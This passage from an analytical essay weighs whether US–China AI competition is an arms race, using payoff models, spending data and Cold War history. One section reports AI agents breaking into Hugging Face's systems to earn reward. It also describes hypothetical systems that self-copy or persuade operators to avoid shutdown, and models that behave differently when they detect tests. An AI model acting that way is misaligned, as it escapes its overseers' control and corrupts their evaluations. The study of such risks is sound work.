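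A lone racer's expected payoff is then 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q. The expected payoff for the country that held back is −10(1 − q) − 100q, or −10 − 90q. If both race, each is equally likely to win or lose, so the gains and losses cancel out and each country's expected payoff is −100p.

| Risk with one racer (q) | Risk with two racers (p) | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
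|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2 | 7.8 | −11.8 | −5 |
| 10% | 15% | 2 | −1 | −19 | −15 |
| 10% | 30% | 2 | −1 | −19 | −30 |

With risks of 2 and 5 percent, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 7.8 instead of 2 if the rival holds back, and −5 instead of −11.8 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get −5, though each would get 2 if both held back.

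With risks of 10 and 15 percent, racing alone is worth only −1, so a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it will also race, because −15 is better than −19. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects of the other.

When the risk if both countries race rises to 30 percent, each does best by holding back, whatever the other does. A country that holds back while its rival races gets −19, but it would get −30 if it raced too.

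Racing alone stops being worthwhile when q passes about 7 percent. Katzke and Futerman claim that a "non-negligible" danger is enough to make both countries prefer restraint, but most people would call a 2 percent chance of catastrophe non-negligible, and in this game that is too low to have this effect. Their claim makes more sense given their assumption that governments want security rather than domination. If winning were worth only 2, the same as mutual restraint, any risk would make racing alone a mistake. Their trust dilemma therefore fits a government that races out of fear better than it fits the Trump administration, if the administration's talk of "global dominance" is sincere.

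The worse it would be to lose the race, the more a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. With risks of 10 and 15 percent, a country that loses 10 points if its rival wins should hold back if it is more than 57 percent sure that its rival will too. But Katzke and Futerman say that a government concerned with survival would regard being at a rival's mercy as no better than human extinction. If the country loses 100 points instead, it has to be about 94 percent sure. The fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage therefore makes it more dangerous to trust the rival, as well as making the race itself more dangerous.

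Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He preferred "the slavery of the Nazis" to any chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Katzke and Futerman do not expect governments to be so selfless, but they hope self-interest will be enough.

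*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two countries deciding whether to deploy an AI system first. In the model, a catastrophe would harm both countries equally, whichever deployed first, so the size of the harm does not affect either country's decision to go first. A worse catastrophe therefore does not deter them, and it widens the range of conditions in which rational governments deploy a system even though the expected result, allowing for the risk, is a loss.

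The worked example gives a similar answer when p equals q, meaning that a second racer adds no danger. Restraint against a determined rival becomes attractive only if the second project makes a catastrophe considerably more likely. The second project might do this by pressuring the first to hurry or by creating another chance for a dangerous system to escape.

Other models leave more room for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes four strategic situations. In one, both countries prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage of it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*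 (2025), cooperation depends largely on how quickly others notice that a country has broken an agreement. If they notice at once, the country that cheated may have only an even chance of winning the race that follows.

### How a race could make AI harder to control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes three dangers for a country that races: its rival might win, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI, which is the only new danger of the three. The paper treats an attack by a threatened rival as less certain than Katzke and Futerman do, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to fight a nuclear power over it. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence are also unlikely to build it carefully.

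War could still come through miscalculation, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and each side might enter a crisis believing it would win. A country falling behind might also let computers decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system.

The case for worrying about control begins with training. Developers reward behaviour that seems to be what they want, and a capable system may find a way to earn the reward without doing what they intended. Even when it behaves well, they usually do not know why. A system with different goals might act the same way in training and then behave differently once people start using it.

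Such a system could endanger people without hating them. Stephen Hawking compared people to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project. More resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, and being switched off would almost always prevent it from succeeding. A superintelligence might therefore copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operators to leave it running.

A race would make these problems harder to solve. Each country would have less time and would be tempted to shift researchers and money from safety to making its systems more powerful. Secrecy would keep outsiders from finding mistakes and make it harder for rivals to work together on safety. The least cautious developer might decide the outcome for everyone. A survey in 2020 found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence, and some of the people running them dismissed safety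 concerns.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The paper cites 2026 reports by OpenAI, the testing organisation METR and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The best-known case began as a cybersecurity test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

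OpenAI and METR each published a report on the incident on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation* examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

The incident is good evidence that agents can work together to attack outsiders. If they broke the rules to get reward, it also fits the worry about how developers train AI systems. The incident makes it hard to argue that AI systems will simply do as they are told.

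Still, the incident was far less serious than the feared case, in which a superintelligent system seeks lasting power over people and nobody can stop it. The agents were not superintelligent, they broke rules to earn a reward, and OpenAI was able to investigate the incident and report on it afterwards. The incident is not evidence that competition with China was to blame, because a company without foreign rivals could also have run a badly controlled test.

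A successful test would not be conclusive either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A developer in a hurry might accept a good result without checking whether the model had recognised the test.

### Disputed risk estimates

Experts disagree widely about how likely the feared outcome is. In a large survey in 2023, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though this does not mean they expected it to succeed. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

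James Fearon is more sceptical and asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is true, but it doesn't help us decide whether the risk is 2 percent or 10 percent, and in the worked example the right policy depends on which it is.

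Leaders may not need to be sure of the danger to decide against racing. A government that thought the risk from racing alone was equally likely to be 2 or 20 percent would have to act on the average of 11 percent, well above the point where racing alone stops being worthwhile. But its rival might estimate a lower risk and race anyway. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether racing alone is worth the risk.

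### The careful leader and the frustrated laggard

Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the danger to argue for racing. In his 2024 essay he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the country in front could use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view a tie is the worst situation, since neither side can slow down without falling behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* supports part of this, finding that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when countries are closely matched.

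*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that the leader must also want to use its lead this way. According to the paper, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. China would also have to let the United States finish without starting a war, and then either accept American terms or collapse without causing intolerable harm. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war makes this harder to believe, because a larger American lead would give China more reason to attack.

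Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine how the trailing state would behave. In their model, two states learn more about a dangerous technology over time. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or choose a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both. They assume that each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

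The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a laggard deploys an unsafe technology when it is desperate not to lose and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win by cutting corners on safety, it waits unless it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous laggard to a runner who is behind but could still win by cheating. Runners who are far behind give up, and those who are level have less need to cheat. Britain would probably not risk deploying an unsafe weapon to beat the United States to it, but Russia might.

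A leader with a capable and hostile rival may then also take more risks, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better, so the danger to both can fall.

So a race with a careful leader may be safer than a tie, provided that the laggard is either not very hostile or hopelessly behind. The United States and China do not fit this description well, because they are bitter rivals and Chinese companies are close enough behind for a gamble to look worthwhile. But the model is very simple. Each state has three levels of knowledge, and in the basic version the technology becomes perfectly safe at the third. A version without that guarantee gives broadly similar results, but nobody knows how many steps a real government would need or whether AI would become safer with each one.

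Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to justify helping one great power catch up or pull ahead. Reducing hostility is safer, because in the model it never increases the minimum risk of disaster and often lowers it.

### Helping a rival to be safe

If a rival's accident could be a disaster for everyone, even a country that wants to win should share what it learns about controlling AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends this and gives a Cold War precedent. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, since it gained nothing from a Soviet officer being able to launch a missile on his own.

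But safety improvements can backfire if they make a dangerous technology just safe enough to use. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, where hostility is fairly low, both states always deploy their most powerful technology if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can settle on deploying nothing while one is ahead. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21 percent to 16 percent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

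The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose safety research cuts the risks from 10 and 15 percent to 2 and 5 percent. If the countries were holding back because they trusted each other, each would now do better by racing, and the chance of a catastrophe would rise from zero to 5 percent. If they were already racing, that chance would fall from 15 to 5 percent. The second case is probably closer to the present, since American and Chinese companies keep releasing more capable models. Sharing safety methods would therefore probably do more good than harm.

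## The view that AI competition is not an arms race

Critics of the comparison with the nuclear arms race make two distinct complaints that are easily confused. They say that AI is not a weapon, so countries that compete over it are not necessarily arming. They also say that nobody can win the competition the way the United States won the race to the Moon. This second complaint is a reason to doubt politicians who promise victory, but a much weaker reason to reject the comparison, because nobody could win the nuclear build-up either.

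### What scholars take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched databases and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and kept 43 for her review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She left out works that discussed the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations about AI, and proposals to extend existing treaties to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

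The 43 works deal with four kinds of problem: how societies first tried to control a new technology in the 1940s, how rivals can avoid war, what international institutions AI needs, and how governments should regulate safety at home. The works on domestic regulation have little to do with the Cold War. They compare AI companies with the operators of nuclear power stations, who must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit. The objection that AI is unlike a warhead therefore does not apply to these works.

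Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Some prefer the term "technology race" and accept that such a race could include an arms race in military uses of AI. Hatz does not count how many authors take each position. Her selection rules favour people who find nuclear history useful, yet even they mostly avoid the term "arms race".

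She defends the comparison by pointing out that authors use it for more than copying nuclear policies. They also use it to find a vocabulary for thinking about strategy, to learn what has failed, and to make radical proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a precedent for putting AI under international control. Differences between AI and nuclear technology can be instructive too. Many authors have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and several concluded that software would be much harder to monitor than nuclear material.

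This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but if similarities and differences both count as lessons, no comparison could fail. This reasoning also leaves open whether the United States and China are in an arms race.

### A technology with many uses

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks AI competition is not an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. Unlike an extra warhead, which had one use, a better AI model does not necessarily arm the country that builds it.

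Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, had already argued that AI "is not a strategic weapon". They asked what anyone could be racing towards, given that the same methods are used to recognise objects in pictures and to compose symphonies. For the foreseeable future, they expected AI to bring only gradual improvements to existing military systems such as drones. That forecast looks poor, at least for cyberattacks, after Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face.

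A common reply is that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which Hatz lists among the similarities that authors mention most often. The similarity is only partial, because turning a civilian nuclear programme into a weapons programme takes extra work that inspectors can look for. The same AI model may both write software for a shop and search for weaknesses in an enemy's network.

Scharre's own account of the industrial revolution offers a better reply, because it shows that factories and steam engines helped determine which countries conquered others, even though they were not weapons. Between 1830 and 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which was slow to industrialise. China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900, when Europe's share was 62 percent. By 1914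 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

A general-purpose technology can matter more to military power than any single weapon. But the military gains from the industrial revolution took generations, and they were largest against countries that had barely industrialised. No European power used them to establish lasting rule over the others. The United States and China both have advanced AI industries, so their position is closer to that of Britain and Germany than that of Britain and India.

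### How much armed forces spend on AI

Scharre also applies a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. In an arms race, according to Wallace, the military spending of two or more countries grows abnormally fast at the same time, driven by military rivalry rather than domestic pressures. The countries must have roughly comparable strength and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by as much as 25.

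Scharre concedes that the United States and China arguably have comparable strength and linked policies, but he thinks spending on military AI falls short of an arms race. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he still considered the competition "clearly not an arms race", citing an estimate of about 1 percent from a couple of years before. He said a share that small meant AI was "not even a priority", whatever defence leaders claimed.

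The Pentagon has since asked for much more. Its request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure, $2.9 billion for other AI projects and $53.6 billion for drones and related programmes.

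| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development (outside estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 | AI and autonomous systems (request) | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027 | AI alone (request) | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
| 2027 | AI and drones (request) | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

These figures do not measure quite the same thing, and money requested may not be spent. The $46 billion is for an effort lasting several years, according to MeriTalk. The drone money includes $14.4 billion for defending against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its bill for the same year, shows only $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, though the Pentagon had asked for most of its drone money outside the regular annual bill. Even so, Scharre's figure of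 about 1 percent is no longer a reliable guide to what the American government wants to spend.

Janes reports that the total defence request for 2027 was 42 percent higher than the year before. That is far above Wallace's threshold, but most of the increase was unrelated to AI, and one year's request isn't enough to show an arms race. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the committee's recommendation as the largest annual investment of its kind in American history, adjusted for inflation. That investment would still be 3.22 percent of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

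A deeper problem with Scharre's use of the test is that Wallace asked how fast military spending was growing, whereas Scharre mostly shows how little of it went to AI, and a small programme can grow very quickly. Armed forces can also buy or adapt systems that companies developed with their own money, so a defence budget may understate how much military AI a country could have. Scharre answers that most private investment in AI does not go into weapons, which is true but does not show what the resulting systems can do. Because Wallace requires abnormal growth on both sides, American figures alone cannot show that there is an arms race.

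Scharre prefers to describe an "adoption competition", in which armed forces try to find good uses for technology that both countries have. He told Rodriguez that if American companies were six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but the American military was at least five years behind the companies, the companies' lead would not matter in a war. This argument is persuasive as long as the military remains slow. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has ordered it to put AI into various military systems on the principle that "speed wins". If the military catches up with the companies, a lead of several months will matter more.

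### Dangers without an arms race

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but is still concerned about the competition. He thinks "security dilemma" describes it better, and that the competition could leave both countries worse off even if neither spends much. Poison gas in the First World War is an example. Germany pursued it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and both sides were using it before the war ended. In Scharre's account, it added to soldiers' suffering without giving either side a significant advantage.

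AI could do something similar by speeding up war. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster but worse. An army that insisted on human judgement might lose to one that did not, so rival armies might each automate more than they wanted to. Automated trading can similarly make stock prices collapse within moments, but exchanges can halt trading, while no authority can halt a war between great powers.

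Scharre's other worry is that armed forces will rush untested systems into use. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The Osprey had no close foreign rival, which shows that a military can skip tests without an arms race, but competition would add to the existing pressures.

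Scharre expects several of the harms people associate with arms races. He wants officials to stop calling AI competition an arms race, because the claim itself might lead other countries to skip tests.

### Profit, trade and leaking knowledge

Companies decide which AI models to train, whereas governments set the size of nuclear arsenals. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* stresses that these companies are driven by profit, that the leading ones are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. Commercial motives matter because Wallace's definition of an arms race excludes build-ups with domestic causes. OpenAI would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI companies, since Google or Anthropic could take its customers.

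But companies and armed forces are becoming less separate. Chatham House (2026) finds that investment in AI with both civilian and military uses is accelerating around the world and that commercial AI companies are increasingly involved in defence. The Pentagon's 2027 request would also fund government-owned computing infrastructure. And a Chinese official who worries about an American model that can break into computer networks would worry just as much whether the company built it for profit or for the Pentagon.

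American and Chinese developers also learn from each other far more openly than nuclear scientists did. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) give many examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on a model Meta had released, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Competitors still learned that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

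Developers can also borrow from a better model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson conclude that an American company that speeds up may also speed up its Chinese competitors.

The Manhattan Project leaked too, so leaks do not set AI apart from the bomb as much as proponents of this view suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concluded that even security like that at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first bombs, would not keep the key ideas about AI from rivals. The difference is speed, since the Soviet Union took four years to test its own bomb and China took four months to produce a rival to OpenAI's o1 model.

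Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last. For decades, only a few producers have been able to make stealth aircraft or the machines that print the most advanced chips, because the work takes factories, capital and practical skill that nobody can copy from a paper. AI depends on those chips, so part of the American lead may be harder to copy than the ideas behind AI.

The United States and China also trade with each other more than the superpowers did during the Cold War. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. Such sales benefit both countries, whereas an extra Soviet missile never benefited both superpowers. But trade and arms races can coexist, since Britain and Germany traded heavily while they competed to build battleships before 1914.

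Trade can even cause rivalry. Chatham House finds that worries about dependence on foreign technology are pushing more countries to develop their own AI and to seek "chokepoints", supplies that other countries need and that they can cut off. NIPP, the think tank that rejected the idea of a "decent peace" with China, argues that Beijing uses state power to keep trade lopsided in favour of its companies. On that view, technological competition is really a contest over the political order, which trade in chips will not end.

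### A contest without a finish line

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that AI competition has no single finish line. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he distinguishes between contests over the best models, computing power, whose technology other countries use, and putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. A country can lead in one and trail in another.

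The United States is ahead in the most advanced models, but Kahl thinks its lead is narrower than it once looked and already makes little difference for tasks such as translation or routine programming. Its advantage in computing power is larger. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's total, and Chinese companies around 10 percent. China may do better at spreading cheaper, slightly less capable models and at applying AI to machines and infrastructure. Kahl calls the likely result an asymmetric "AI bipolarity", in which the two leading powers have different strengths.

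Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that to win, one country would have to conquer the other, destroy its ability to do AI research and watch it forever, or threaten it with annihilation. They think politicians who want this should say so instead of talking about a race. Otherwise, in their view, a lead in AI is valuable in the same way as a lead in any major industry, and governments should weigh it against other goals, as they do with medicines or cars. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, also doubts that anyone will gain a decisive advantage. He would rather the two countries tried to "win the AI future", which includes getting companies and workers to use AI.

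These are good arguments against the Trump administration's "roadmap to victory", but not against the nuclear comparison. The nuclear build-up had no finish line either, although Kahl thinks the American government treated it as a contest with a single finish line, as it did the space race.

Kahl's separate contests are a more serious difference. Officials could compare warheads and missiles, however imperfectly, but nobody can say how many factory robots make up for a weaker language model. That could calm the rivalry, since each country can be ahead at something, or make it worse if each measures itself against the other's strengths. Kahl and Mitre counted at least five distinct races with China in an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. By 2026 Kahl had given up the idea of a single winner and was calling the race a myth, but he still expected a long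 competition and still saw a danger in selling China high-end chips.

### China's aims and the "Cold War mentality"

The United States and China may not be in the same contest if China's government wants something different from AI. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, cites an AI expert from a leading Chinese university who spoke at a meeting in Tokyo co-organised by Kulacki's employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists. The expert said that hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies are competing to sell useful products, many of them in robotics and manufacturing. The largest companies are also pursuing AGI, but according to the expert, AGI does not drive Communist Party policy or most investment.

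This account comes second-hand from one unnamed person, but it fits the government blueprint that focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Kulacki also says the Party's aims go beyond commerce, since it regards AI as one of its tools for governing 1.4 billion people.

Two countries could be in an arms race even if their aims differed. The superpowers favoured different weapons in the 1950s and still feared each other. Skill in robotics and manufacturing also helps a country make drones, so one that only wanted better factories could alarm its neighbours. The expert's account is stronger evidence against the narrower claim that both governments are racing to build superintelligence.

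Chinese officials commonly reject the Cold War comparison altogether. They accuse Washington of a "Cold War mentality", meaning that it treats China as an enemy to contain when both countries could gain from cooperation. The phrase is convenient for a government that wants the United States to lift its controls on chips, just as talk of a race is convenient for American companies that want fewer rules. The accusation is about American motives, so it could be correct even if China is building up its own military AI.

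Chinese strategists use Cold War ideas when they write about security. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* describes their emphasis on "asymmetric strategic stability", in which unequal powers remain vulnerable to each other. This is a version of the reasoning behind mutual assured destruction. Chinese military writers have also considered the faster wars that worry Scharre. He cites a 2016 article on a Chinese military website by Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, as one source for the idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

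### The charge of mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether abandoning regulation would make a country safer even if the AI arms race is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and blames the belief's popularity partly on companies that prefer freedom to accountability.

The belief depends on three promises, and Abiri thinks all of them are false. One is that a country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead. He answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country would give up safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears.

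Abiri also disputes the promise that fewer rules mean faster progress, arguing that clear rules reduce the uncertainty that can paralyse investment and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. This may be true of well-designed rules, but it is too optimistic as a general claim. American companies gained most of the world's AI computing power in a country with little regulation of AI, and some safety rules are worth having even though they slow companies down.

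Abiri expects each country's attempt to get ahead to leave all of them more vulnerable, contrary to the last promise, that speed brings security. The first threats are cyberattacks and disinformation, which become easier if nobody has to label AI-generated material or pay for the harm it causes. Next, AI systems could help small groups make biological weapons that once required a state laboratory. Eventually, countries might rush to deploy AGI that they cannot control.

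The title plays on mutual assured destruction. The threat of nuclear retaliation made governments more careful, but weak AI rules in two countries only expose people to more danger, much of it from criminals and accidents that no threat of retaliation would deter.

There is good evidence for the American half of the charge. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but did not enact it. The ban's supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Hegseth has used almost exactly the reasoning that Abiri describes, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system's behaviour does not match what people want.

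It is less clear that competition limits regulation in China. Abiri argues that it does so in both countries, but Kulacki reports that China's leaders have put considerable effort into governing AI and seem more concerned about its social and political effects than American politicians are. Both men could be partly right, because rules that protect the Party's control do not necessarily prevent accidents. But the deregulation is not mutual if China keeps its safeguards while the United States drops them.

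Abiri's point about fast diffusion also makes his remedy harder to achieve. If dangerous abilities spread between countries within months, strict American rules cannot stop people from getting them through foreign models. The rules would still delay access wherever American companies reach a dangerous ability first, and they would prevent some accidents at home, but lasting protection would require similar rules in China.

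Arbel and Tokson also think that talking about an arms race can help start one. If they are right, the claim that there is no race becomes less accurate each year that governments act as if there is one. Separate evidence is needed to show how far the two countries are responding to each other.

### If superintelligence is near

Most of these objections assume that AI will spread through economies and armed forces over years, with both countries having roughly the same technology. A superintelligence could make that assumption wrong, especially if it could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, which AI Frontiers also considers possible. AI's thousands of civilian uses would matter much less to a government that feared losing its deterrent. Armed forces are usually slow to adopt new technology, but that would offer less protection if the system itself could plan and carry out an attack.

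Arbel and Tokson accept that the strategic advantages could be enormous, but they doubt that self-improving AI systems would produce a lasting lead, because progress in most technologies brings diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would still be scarce. They also note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. Their main answer, though, is that building a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it would be "a race toward a brick wall". Unlike the argument in their title, this one allows that there might be a race. They say that nobody should run in it, which puts them close to the writers who see rivals riding the same tiger.

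A government can plan without being certain which future is coming. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman recommend choosing a most likely scenario and then testing policies against more dangerous ones, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP. Scharre's advice to test military AI thoroughly before using it makes sense whether or not superintelligence is only a few years away, but the case for selling advanced chips to China is much weaker if it is.

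## Whether the rivals' build-ups drive each other

People who call the Cold War competition an arms race assume that each superpower built nuclear weapons at least partly because the other did. American strategists were already disputing this in the 1970s. The dispute matters for AI because one country's restraint can slow its rival only if the rival is responding to what that country does.

### Richardson's equations

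Lewis Fry Richardson's model shows most clearly what it would mean for two countries to drive each other. Let x be the level of one country's arms and y the level of the other's, in any convenient unit. The speed at which each level changes is then

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The term ay represents the first country's reaction to its rival's arms. The more the rival has, the faster the first country adds to its own, and a measures how strongly it reacts. The term −mx represents the slowing effect of cost and fatigue, which grows with the country's own arsenal. Richardson used g for grievances and ambitions that would make the country arm even if its rival had no arms. It can also stand for domestic pressures, such as a missile factory that needs orders. The second equation works the same way for the other country, with b, n and h.

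Suppose that a and b are 1, m and n are 2, and g and h are 10. If both countries start with nothing, each begins arming at a rate of 10. They slow down as costs mount, and each stops at an arsenal of 10, where the rate is 10 − 20 + 10 = 0. If neither reacted to the other, a and b would be 0 and each would stop at 5, so half of each arsenal exists because of the rival's.

Now suppose a and b are 2 and m and n are 1. When each country has 10, each grows at a rate of 20 − 10 + 10 = 20. At 100 each, the rate is 110, and they never stop growing. In general, the rivals' build-ups level off if a times b is less than m times n, and grow without limit if it is greater.

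### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

By the early 1970s, many critics of American nuclear policy believed in a runaway arms race, in which Washington exaggerated future Soviet forces, built enough weapons to match the exaggeration, and so gave Moscow a reason to build more. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, tested the claim of exaggeration against 51 declassified American forecasts of how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy.

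Wohlstetter took the forecasts from the budget statements that secretaries of defense gave Congress between 1962 and 1971. He preferred these to intelligence reports because the secretaries used them directly to justify weapons. Each forecast had a high and a low number, and he compared both with what the Soviet Union actually deployed.

| Soviet weapon | Number of forecasts | Middle of the forecast range, as an average share of the actual number | Forecasts whose high number was above the actual number |
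|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 67% | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 2 |

The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two of the 51 cases. The errors look worse without the missiles that the Americans could already see. By that count, the Soviet Union added on average three times as many intercontinental missiles as the middle forecast, and twice as many submarine-launched ones. In April 1965 Robert McNamara saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. In January 1968 he reported that its intercontinental missile launchers had increased from 340 to 720 in a year.

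Wohlstetter thought the missile gap helped cause these mistakes, because such a public overestimate encouraged officials to estimate low afterward. The gap itself was only partly an overestimate, since Americans expected too many Soviet intercontinental missiles but missed a roughly equal number of shorter-range ones.

Wohlstetter also denied that a country which overestimates a threat must build more. McNamara decided against a thick missile defence for American cities because the Soviet Union could add enough missiles to defeat it, so a large threat led him to do less. In the early 1950s, the United States spent heavily on air defences partly because planners expected no intercontinental missiles until the late 1960s. Wohlstetter pointed out that the theory is true by definition if doing nothing also counts as a reaction.

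His second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), dealt with American spending. In 1974 dollars, the budget for long-range nuclear forces and defences against Soviet ones fell from well over $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The area American long-range weapons could destroy had roughly halved since 1960. Wohlstetter suspected people missed the decline because they argued about every new missile but hardly noticed when the air force retired old weapons, including nearly 1,500 medium bombers. Soviet spending rose steadily, about as fast as the Soviet economy. He refused to call this a race because the two sides were "moving in quite different directions".

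The evidence against a spiral in American spending is strong, but falling budgets do not show that the Americans ignored the Soviet Union. A country can respond to a rival with better weapons that cost less. Wohlstetter himself attributed the American shift from bombs to missiles mainly to the growth of Soviet air defences. Although the average explosive power of American offensive warheads fell sharply, their number rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, so a Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen a build-up.

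### The best case for action and reaction

*Foreign Policy* printed several replies alongside Wohlstetter's second article. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, who both supported arms control, accused him of attacking a straw man, since no serious analyst believed that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces. They also thought he had chosen an example that suited his argument. American officials underestimated the number of Soviet missiles but overestimated how soon those missiles would become accurate and carry several warheads, and they greatly overestimated Soviet missile defences.

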